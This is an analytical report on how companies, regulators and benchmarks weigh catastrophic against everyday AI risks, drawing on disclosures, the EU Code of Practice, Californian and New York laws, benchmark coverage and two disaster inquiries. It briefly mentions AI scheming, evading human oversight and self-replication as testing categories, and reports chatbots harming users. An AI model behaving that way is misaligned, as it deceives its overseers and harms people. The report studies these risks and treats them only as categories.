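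Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI* notes that the law requires companies to disclose only risks "to which reasonable investors would attach importance". The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive". Warning of a loss in advance makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told. This gives companies a reason to mention many threats to their share price, but not to work out which AI risk could kill the most people.

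The speed of the increase is another reason for caution, because the danger from AI is unlikely to have grown sevenfold in two years. Companies used more AI over that period, and their lawyers could read one another's filings. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise grew much more slowly than risk disclosure, from 1.5% in 2021 to only 2.7% in 2025.

The Conference Board also surveyed 130 executives, mostly at listed US companies, about the AI risks most significant to their own company. Cybersecurity and data breaches came first at 58%, followed by privacy at 33%. These answers are also concentrated on a few risks, and asking about "their company" encourages executives to think first about harm to the business.

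### Recognizing a risk and working on it

Companies can acknowledge a risk without acting on it. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of about 500 organizations, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Inaccuracy was a highly relevant risk for 74% of respondents, and cybersecurity for 72%. For almost every kind of risk, more organizations considered it relevant than were actively mitigating it. The gap was especially wide for intellectual property infringement and personal privacy.

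Those two risks are familiar, and both can lead to expensive lawsuits. If mitigation lags even for these, a list of the risks a company acknowledges is a poor guide to what it is doing about them.

McKinsey, a consultancy, has a commercial interest in finding that companies need to do more. It found that organizations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were more likely to report large benefits from AI, and presents this as evidence that such investment creates value. The benefits could equally have come first, since a company that earns a lot from AI can afford to spend more on managing it. Stanford University's AI Index team also worked on the survey, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that the survey didn't include responses from China. Respondents were often responsible for AI governance, risk management or investment at the organizations they described,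 so they may have overstated how much those organizations were doing.

In a larger McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people which AI risks their organizations were working to mitigate. The answer categories include privacy, fairness, physical safety, national security and two kinds of cyberattack. Biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems have no categories of their own, so a respondent whose company was working on either would have to choose a broader one. Respondents whose organizations gained most from AI reported mitigating more risks than others did, but there were only 92 of them.

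### Why a company's register can shrink a public catastrophe

An enterprise risk register measures harm to the organization itself, so it leaves out most harm to strangers, as the bank example showed. The company's own financial loss is also limited, because shareholders can generally lose no more than the value of their shares, and a bankrupt company can't pay victims more than it and its insurers have. Once the harm is large enough to destroy the company, further deaths don't increase the loss in its register.

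Suppose a developer worth $2 billion faces two risks. One is a 10% chance that it infringes authors' copyright, costing them $300 million, which it must compensate in full. The other is the 0.5% chance of 2 million deaths used earlier to test the risk matrix. At $10 million per death, the value used in the comparison with Jones's figures, that loss would be $20 trillion.

| | Copyright infringement | Catastrophe |
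|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 0.5% |
| Harm to other people | $300 million | $20 trillion |
| Loss to the company | $300 million | $2 billion |
| Expected harm to other people | $30 million | $100 billion |
| Expected loss to the company | $30 million | $10 million |

The company's expected loss from copyright infringement is three times its expected loss from the catastrophe, but the catastrophe's expected harm to other people is more than 3,000 times the copyright loss. A safeguard costing $20 million that halved the chance of the catastrophe would save the company $5 million on average and prevent $50 billion of expected harm to others. A manager who applied the marginal rule to the company's own losses would reject the safeguard.

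The ceiling matters less for bigger companies. A developer worth $2 trillion has an expected loss of $10 billion from the same catastrophe, far more than from the copyright claim. The two expected losses are equal for a company worth $6 billion. Since the study by Saeri and colleagues covers the world's largest companies, the risk of bankruptcy alone is a weak explanation for which risks those companies leave out.

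A company may also doubt that it would have to pay. Investigators might not trace an attack to its model, or a court might put all the blame on the attacker. If the developer thinks it would have only a 1% chance of losing everything after the disaster, and would otherwise lose nothing, the break-even value rises from $6 billion to $600 billion. Uncertainty about liability could therefore lead even companies far too big for the ceiling to matter much to give catastrophes less weight in their risk registers.

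A matrix can shrink them further. If the top impact band is "over $100 million", both risks get a severity score of 5, whatever the company is worth. On the British likelihood bands, the copyright claim scores 4 and the catastrophe 2, so multiplying gives 20 for copyright and 10 for the catastrophe. For the company worth $2 trillion, this reverses the order that its own interests would suggest, because its expected loss from the catastrophe is over 300 times as large as from the copyright claim.

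Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, criticized enterprise risk management more broadly in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), an essay about the financial crisis. He argued that it had come to follow the logic of the audit trail and failed to deal with connections between organizations' risks. AI creates many such connections. If thirty banks use the same model and it fails, each bank may record a manageable supplier problem in its risk register, while the public faces thirty failures at once. The risk from competitive dynamics fits a register even less well. It comes from how companies respond to one another, so it is hard to name one employee responsible for it or one measure that would remove it.

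Risk managers could reasonably reply that a register is meant to help an organization meet its objectives, not to measure harm to society, and that product safety teams, engineers and regulators protect the public. This defence is fair where those groups exist and have enough authority, as in aviation. It is less convincing for a new technology whose developers know more about its dangers than regulators do.

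They could also point out that a company can easily correct the problem on paper, by making the prevention of deaths one of its objectives or by adding a second impact column for harm to people outside the company. In the example, that column would show $20 trillion. But the extra column wouldn't change who pays for the safeguard, so the company would also need a reason to act on the figure, such as stricter liability, a legal requirement or a fixed limit on the risk it will accept. Because companies keep their registers private, it is hard to know how many already have such a column.

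### What disclosures can't show about spending and causes

Saeri and colleagues originally hoped to link each risk with the mitigations companies use against it. They found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation, but almost never in enough detail to show which risk it addressed. Since 68 acknowledged any risk, at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging a risk.

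It is impossible to estimate from companies' disclosures how much they spend on each risk. A company may work on preventing biological misuse but publish little about it for fear of helping attackers, which could make it look careless. Another could look responsible because it advertises its principles on fairness, even if nobody there tests for bias.

The researchers propose rules under which all large companies would report on a small common set of risks, each industry would add the risks to which it is vulnerable, and developers and other groups would add the risks for which they are responsible. Companies would also state which mitigation addresses which risk. As a precedent, the study cites research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made emissions reporting mandatory. Emissions are much easier to measure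 than AI safety work, though, and a rule that requires only acknowledgements could produce more defensive paragraphs.

The common set also needs careful thought. The researchers give the example of AI-enabled cyber threats, which many companies already acknowledge. Reporting on dangerous capabilities or competitive dynamics would depend mostly on the requirements for each industry and role, so the scheme would do little about these risks unless developers had to cover them.

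The data can't show that flat lists or matrices caused the pattern. The researchers applied the list of 24 risks to documents that companies had written for other purposes. They didn't record whether each company used a flat list, a matrix or neither, and they studied each company at a single point in time.

Other influences seem at least as likely. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 60% of respondents said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, shapes their responsible AI practices. Fewer named the two documents on managing AI risk, with 36% citing the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and 33% citing NIST's AI framework. A badly designed framework could still do some damage if it influenced a third of these organizations.

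Saeri and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could check whether companies that mention NIST's framework acknowledge a different mix of risks from similar companies that don't mention it. Companies that adopt the framework probably already took AI risk more seriously, so following the same companies from before they adopted it to a year or two afterwards would be more informative.

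## How catastrophic AI risks fare in compliance work

Most companies decide for themselves whether to say anything about catastrophic AI risks. Developers of the most capable models have less freedom, because Europe, California and New York require them to assess and report on some of the gravest harms separately from the general list of risks. If companies neglect grave risks because the lists are unranked, the risks covered by these rules should be getting plenty of attention.

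### The EU's four compulsory risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced models that could spread widely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet those duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. The Commission could not start enforcing the rules until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

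The Code covers copyright in a separate chapter, so a company that follows it never has to rank infringement against biological weapons. Under the safety and security chapter, every signatory must assess four risks:

- CBRN attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
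- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Each company must also look for other systemic risks. It lists candidates from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Commission's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The company then decides which candidates are systemic based on, among other things, whether the harm could happen very quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse. These features are related to severity, but the Commission sets no minimum death toll or financial loss.

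At the next stage, the company explicitly estimates the severity and probability of each risk, in any of the formats described earlier, including a risk matrix. However, it decides whether a risk is acceptable mainly by using *tiers*, which must be measurable and describe what the model can do. The tiers may also include the risk estimates. The company must use tiers for the four named risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

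The Commission numbers the four risks but doesn't rank them. If a company concluded that a CBRN attack would kill a thousand times as many people as a manipulation campaign, the Code's only guidance on dividing testing staff between the two would be the general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. The order matters less than in an ordinary risk register, though, because a signatory may release a model only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable, with a safety margin. This is a fixed limit of the kind discussed earlier, except that each company sets its own.

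### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law mainly requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and protect whistleblowers. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

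New York's RAISE Act now uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Older summaries, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), give the outdated threshold of 100 deaths. California's legislators also lowered their threshold, which was 100 people in an earlier draft analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

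These thresholds are much lower than the ones in the survey of 272 experts.

| Harm from one incident | Under both state laws | On the experts' severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| 51 serious injuries, no deaths | Catastrophic | Level 2, minor |
| 51 deaths | Catastrophic | Level 3, substantial |
| $1.1 billion in damage | Catastrophic | Level 4, severe |
| 2 million deaths | Catastrophic | Level 5, catastrophic |

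The death and financial limits in the legal threshold are much closer in value than those in the survey. At $10 million per death, the value used earlier, 51 deaths are worth about half the financial limit. But the laws don't rank harms above the threshold, so a 51-death accident and a pandemic would fall into the same legal category.

Both laws also limit the kinds of harm that count. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists four for California: a model helps create a CBRN weapon, conducts a cyberattack, does something that would be a crime if a human did it, or evades its developer's or user's control. California's list omits mass manipulation, which the EU's includes.

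### How developers choose which risks to track

Several developers had safety frameworks before these rules existed. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would track a risk only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would address that risk through other policies.

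Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, since a company can't check a threshold it can't measure, but the requirement has nothing to do with severity. A company can test whether a model writes working malware far more easily than whether its products are concentrating political power.

Most developers explain their choices less clearly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, and one complained of a narrow definition of dangerous capabilities with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". Five of the companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks, which differed in coverage. Google DeepMind had added manipulation and misalignment to its framework, while reviewers thought Meta's was inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

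The EU's list may be making frameworks more alike. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer. The example, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), uses the EU's four risks as its main categories and leaves room for others that the developer identifies.

### What public benchmarks test

Developers can do little work on a risk even when it has its own chapter in a framework. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined one kind of work, the public benchmarks that developers use to test their models. The researchers selected five benchmarks from the documentation of five large developers and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. They used a language model to sort the questions by which of the EU's categories each one tests, after checking the model against human labels on 597 questions.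 The categories cover *capabilities* (what a model can do) and *propensities* (how it tends to behave).

| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share across the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
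| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The paper's first version emphasized each category's share of all questions, with hallucination at 53.7% and discriminatory bias at 28.9%. The latest version emphasizes averages that give each benchmark equal weight, with hallucination at 61.6% and unreliable performance second at 31.2%. Discriminatory bias falls to 17.2% because nearly all the questions about it come from one large benchmark, BBQ. Such questions make up 93% of BBQ but an average of about 2% of the other five benchmarks. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can belong to several categories.

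Averaging is probably the better method, because one benchmark, MMLU, supplies 59% of the questions. MMLU's test has only about 14,000 questions, so the 115,700 that Prandi and colleagues counted appear to include its training questions, which developers don't use when they report scores. Under either method, the most important result is that three capabilities central to loss of control have no coverage.

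Some of the other figures are less reliable. The language model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of hallucination and the same number as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is odd for an exam of difficult academic questions. Prandi and colleagues estimated that 88.2% of all questions relate to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is high because they counted every question about hallucination and bias as relevant to it, although only 642 questions test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

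The choice of benchmarks also affects the counts. The researchers' own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but the six benchmarks don't include them. Adding them would have raised the CBRN count. The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort, since one realistic test of whether a model can escape supervision might take longer to build than a thousand multiple-choice questions.

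### What developers test in private

Developers have good reasons not to publish some tests. Questions about making a pathogen could help an attacker, and a model that has seen a test during training may get a misleadingly good score. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use specialized and often confidential evaluations by organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, but object that this work is outside any standard system of public accountability. This is a fair complaint about transparency, but it doesn't show that companies aren't doing the work.

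Developers clearly do test for some catastrophic risks. The AI Safety Index bases its risk assessment grades largely on a survey of the companies and on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests of autonomous AI research, scheming (in which a model covertly pursues its own goals) and misalignment. These overlap considerably with the capabilities that Bench-2-CoP found missing from public benchmarks. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks. The leading developers also tested versions of their models without the usual safeguards, which better shows what a determined attacker could get a model to do.

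The private work also has large gaps. Meta omitted tests of manipulation, and xAI provided no data on AI research capabilities. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral offered reviewers little of substance. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the Index examined. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task, so it provides some of the most direct evidence on weapons risk. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model.

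Filings under the EU Code should eventually provide more information, but mostly to regulators. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report with all the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders therefore can't use these filings to compare how much testing each of the four risks receives.

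### How an average can hide a grave failure

Even when developers test for a grave risk, the result can have little effect on a model's overall score. HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that the AI Safety Index uses as an indicator, ranks models by the simple average of their scores on five tests. These include BBQ, the bias benchmark, and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, some of them about chemical and biological weapons. If a tenth of the HarmBench requests concerned these weapons and a model complied with all of them, its HarmBench score would fall by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its overall score by at most 0.02.

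This can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, two models take a test with ten equally weighted categories, one of which is weapons. An unsafe answer about weapons does 10,000 times as much expected harm as one in any other category.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers about weapons | 40% | 90% |
| Safe answers in each of the other nine categories | 99% | 90% |
| Average score | 93.1% | 90% |
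| Expected harm from one request in each category | 6,000 | 1,001 |

Model X has the better score but about six times the expected harm. A developer could raise the score further by working on profanity, but this would be a poor use of its time.

Averages can also hide everyday harms. COMPL-AI, a set of tests for compliance with the AI Act, combines 27 benchmarks, according to INSAIT, a research institute that helped create it. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo shared the highest aggregate score, 0.89 out of 1, according to *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*. But it scored only 0.46 on discriminatory output, Information Security Buzz reported. A buyer choosing software to screen job applicants would need the discrimination score much more than the aggregate.

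Weighting each category by severity would help, but people would argue about the weights. It is simpler to publish every category's score and set a minimum for the most severe ones. Each category with a minimum needs enough questions for its score to be reliable. With 20 questions on weapons, one wrong answer moves the score by five percentage points, so a safe model could fail by chance.

### Grades for current harms and existential safety

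The AI Safety Index also gives its categories equal weight. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, sorted the index's 37 indicators into six domains. Reviewers graded each company in each domain and could emphasize the indicators they thought most important. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

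The table shows four of the six domains. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and "existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
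| Meta | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Seven companies did worse on existential safety than on current harms, none did better, and xAI and Mistral failed both. Yet existential safety has little effect on the overall ranking. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points out of 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28. If Anthropic had scored zero on existential safety, it would have lost less than 0.3 points, kept its overall C+ and still come first.

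The gap between the two domains is weak evidence about where companies put their effort. Much of the current harms grade depends on benchmarks, which developers can practise for and which reviewers said test "basic functionality". For existential safety, reviewers judged whether companies had a credible plan for an unsolved problem. A company could spend more on existential safety than on current harms and still get a lower grade for it. The reviewers are also experts in AI safety and governance, and several are known for their concern about extreme risks. Not every reviewer graded every domain.

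In risk assessment, the leading three companies got a C+ for testing for dangerous capabilities, close to their grades for current harms. So their low grades for existential safety don't reflect a general neglect of severe risks. They seem to do much better on dangers they can test for in a model they already have.

### The case against a separate track

Any short list of grave risks will leave some out. The surveyed experts, for instance, rated power centralization among the five most severe risks. Under the EU Code, companies have to consider concentration of power when they look for further risks, but they can conclude that their model doesn't pose it. California's four kinds of harm don't include it. A separate track could make this omission worse if executives assume that anything outside it is minor.

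The state laws could also miss harms that build up slowly. The threshold in the New York law, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, applies to deaths or damage "arising from a single incident". If a chatbot encouraged 60 vulnerable people to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would probably not count together toward the threshold. Families have already sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they link to chatbots. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index called developers' focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

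The EU's open-ended search for further risks partly addresses both problems. It would be stronger if companies had to publish their reasons for rejecting a candidate risk. Adding every neglected risk to the compulsory list would be a worse solution, because a list of twenty would again give companies no indication of which risks matter most.

Critics also worry that harms of middling severity will lose attention, and there is plenty of evidence that companies handle these harms badly. SecurityBrief UK reports that the organization Aithos tested 12 models on everyday legal harms and found that each legal provision in the study was violated by most of them. In one scenario, models steered a terminally ill user towards a 30-year financial product. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticized xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

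But work on catastrophic risk didn't necessarily cause these failures. xAI has the weakest published framework of the five and no apparent safety team of any size, so it is hard to argue that preparing for catastrophes used up its resources. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks is a better example, because the company's rule for which risks to track directly changed the status of a less severe harm. Even so, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion elsewhere, and the change of category didn't necessarily reduce the budget for that work.

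Other laws also cover everyday harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in targeting catastrophes. Privacy and discrimination law also applied to these companies long before SB 53. Separate requirements for catastrophic risk therefore usually add to existing duties, although the same compliance team may have to handle both.

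A more serious weakness is that a track controls little if companies can change its rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when risks approach their limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Competitive dynamics have thus weakened the protection against tracked risks, and none of these rules has a track for competitive dynamics as a risk.

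### Do risks with a separate track get more work?

The table roughly compares five kinds of risk, based on the evidence so far. Its last column comes from the study of corporate disclosures and covers the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies. The categories match only approximately across columns.

| Risk | EU Code | California and New York laws | Questions that directly test it in Bench-2-CoP | Developers that acknowledge it |
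|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Compulsory | Named | 48 | 8 of 13 |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Named | 0 on its three central capabilities | 2 of 13 (misalignment) |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Not named | 642 | 6 of 13 (false information) |
| Discrimination | If the company identifies it | Not named | 56,249 | 11 of 13 |
| Power centralization | If the company identifies it | Not named | No such category | 0 of 13 |

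Having a separate track doesn't predict much about how much attention a risk gets here. Neither discrimination nor power centralization has a compulsory place in these rules, yet discrimination gets by far the most attention on both measures and power centralization gets none. Loss of control is on every track but has almost no public tests. Discrimination has long-established laws and a large ready-made benchmark, which seem to matter more than its position on a list of catastrophic risks.

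Much of this evidence is too old to show the full effect of the rules. Prandi and colleagues studied benchmarks built before the Code existed, and most of the corporate documents predate SB 53. The table also leaves out private testing, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control much better.

Comparing companies gives a different result. In the AI Safety Index, four of the five companies with published safety frameworks got a higher grade for risk assessment than for current harms. Of the four without one, three got a lower grade for risk assessment and Mistral failed both. Frameworks could be directing work towards severe risks, or companies that already cared about severe risks may have been more likely to write frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have more money than most of the others and have employed safety researchers for years, and nine companies are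 too few to separate these explanations.

Signing up to a track is not enough. Mistral signed the EU Code and failed all four domains in the table, while Meta publicly refused to sign it in July 2025 and got better grades than Mistral for risk assessment and its safety framework. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the rules, so these grades don't show what signatories do when they might be fined.

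Some signs suggest that the rules are changing companies' work. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation to its framework fits this account, because manipulation is on the EU's compulsory list. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also argues that the Code makes companies consider a wider range of risks than before. But existing practice also influenced the rules. The Commission took existing international approaches into account when it chose the four risks on the list, and developers were already testing for weapons and cyberattacks. Some of the work on these risks would therefore have happened without the list.

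Researchers have the best chance of measuring the effect on manipulation, because the EU Code requires companies to assess it and several developers had previously neglected it. They could count the manipulation tests in each company's system cards before and after August 2026, and do the same for concentration of power, which companies may still leave out. If manipulation tests increased sharply among signatories, while tests of concentration of power and the work of companies outside the Code changed little, the track would be the most likely cause.

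## Two disasters in which risk ratings were examined afterwards

Company reports and published tests don't show what managers believed when they decided how much to spend on a risk. After a disaster, investigators can question those managers and read their files. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board conducted 370 interviews and reviewed over 30,000 documents about a refinery accident for its *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007). The UK COVID-19 Inquiry obtained more than 200 witness statements and could compel evidence. Both investigations examined how a measure or rating of risk had affected preparations, though neither concerned AI.

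### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting a processing unit. Flammable liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) notes that everyone who died was in or near work trailers, some of them only 121 feet from the release.

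At the Board's urging, BP funded an independent review of its five US refineries by a panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker. The Baker Panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety, which means preventing falls, cuts and similar injuries to individual workers, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions of hazardous materials. BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates and took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007), summarizing the findings for its own sites, wrote that the injury data had created a "false sense of confidence".

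A hypothetical refinery shows why the injury rate could not support that conclusion. US employers usually calculate the rate as injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. With 2,000 full-time workers and 40 injuries a year, the refinery has a rate of 2. Better boots and handrails cut the injuries to 20 and the rate to 1. Meanwhile, poor maintenance doubles the annual chance of an explosion as bad as the one at Texas City from 1% to 2%. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.15 to 0.3 a year. But in 98 years out of 100 there is no explosion, so managers see only that injuries have halved.

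The real figures followed a similar pattern. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report on the accident, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), Texas City had the lowest injury rate in its history in 2004, a year in which three workers died there. BP's safety campaigns, goals and rewards also concentrated on injury figures and workers' behaviour. A manager who wanted to do well under this system had good reason to prevent falls and little reason to spend money fixing a faulty alarm.

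OSHA, the government's workplace safety regulator, relied on the same kind of measure. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports the Board's criticism that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and neglected the prevention of rarer catastrophes. OSHA had no refinery profits to protect, so BP's commercial pressures can't explain OSHA's misplaced focus, which suggests that the measure itself was partly at fault.

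### Budgets and maintenance

Besides problems with measurement, the Board found that cost-cutting, a failure to invest and pressure to keep up production had weakened process safety. BP had cut fixed costs by 25% between 1998 and 2000, and in 2004 its executives challenged the refineries to cut another 25% the following year. The refinery ran some equipment until it failed. On the day of the accident, an instrument showed the level in the tower falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound.

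The Baker Panel was more cautious about money. It found that BP had not always provided the resources that process safety needed, but it lacked the evidence to conclude that BP had ever withheld them intentionally. This is compatible with the Board's finding. The panel reviewed safety culture across five sites and did not try to establish what had caused the explosion, while the Board traced the causes of one accident up through the company. An executive can also do great damage by ordering general cost cuts, without ever deciding to spend less on alarms.

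If the injury rate kept improving while maintenance spending fell, it may have made the budget cuts look harmless. But the Board found that surveys, studies and audits had identified serious safety problems at Texas City before the explosion, and that managers had responded too little and too late. A better measure of safety would therefore have removed one source of false reassurance, though managers might still have failed to act.

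The Board accordingly recommended that BP adopt new safety indicators, improve its reporting of incidents and appoint a director with expertise in process safety, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's announcement of the final report. Suitable indicators would include leaks, overdue inspections and alarms that fail when tested. These happen often enough to be counted, and they give some indication of the chance of an explosion before one happens.

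An AI model's average safety score can give the same false reassurance when progress on rude or biased answers hides a failure on weapons.

### Two scenarios for infectious disease

The British government used more than one measure to assess hazards. It assessed diseases separately from floods and blackouts, estimated the deaths each might cause, and ranked an influenza pandemic at or near the top. Its mistake was about diseases other than influenza.

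The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), the last public edition before COVID-19, has two entries for human disease, pandemic influenza and emerging infectious disease. Emerging infectious disease covers newly recognized or spreading illnesses such as Ebola, Zika and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). The Cabinet Office considered it less likely to spread within the UK than pandemic influenza, and far less deadly.

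*Module 1 report* (2024), by Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, published the figures from the classified assessments behind the register. The table combines them with the figures in the public edition.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from an emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, classified | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016, classified | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
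| 2017, public | 20,000 to 750,000 | Up to 100 |
| 2019, classified | 820,000 | 200 |

In 2019, the death toll assumed for influenza was 4,100 times the toll assumed for any other new disease. COVID-19, which belonged in the second category, later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times the assumed toll for that category.

The figure of 200 had a weak basis. The Department of Health took its scenario from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease. Its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called such an event likely, but said it could not yet further estimate the likelihood or impact. Planners reading the assessment saw a specific death toll, which looked much more certain than the advice behind it. Hallett calls the department's sole reliance on SARS a significant error, because it implied that a new disease other than influenza would never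 spread widely enough to become a pandemic.

The two death tolls also rested on different assumptions about countermeasures. In 2019, the influenza scenario left out their effect, while the other scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Part of the 4,100-fold gap therefore came from the assumptions rather than the diseases. An AI risk register could easily contain the same mistake if one team scored its risk before safeguards and another scored its risk after them.

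### Relying on a single scenario

British planners had assumed that the influenza scenario would represent pandemics in general. Hallett found that this left a major gap, because it implied that users of the assessment need not prepare separately for a pandemic of another disease. She recommends assessing a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, had warned in 2010 that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

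Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies team from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. The system was meant to build general capabilities that officials could adapt quickly, and the team lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. This is a fair point about a register of dozens of risks, but it is less persuasive for the risk the government itself considered its greatest, where one extra scenario would have taken very little effort compared with the harm at stake.

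Hallett argues that SARS and MERS had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. She disagrees with the several witnesses and departments that described COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The government's own rules support her view. The 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded only risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. After two dangerous coronaviruses in about a decade, it would have been hard to argue that a coronavirus pandemic was less likely than that.

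Hallett also concludes that planners should give less weight to likelihood, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had advised in a 2021 review. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the Inquiry that very unlikely events can still have huge effects. That is good advice where likelihood is little more than a guess, but it would not have corrected this rating, because a disease expected to kill 200 people would have stayed well below influenza even if planners had ignored likelihood.

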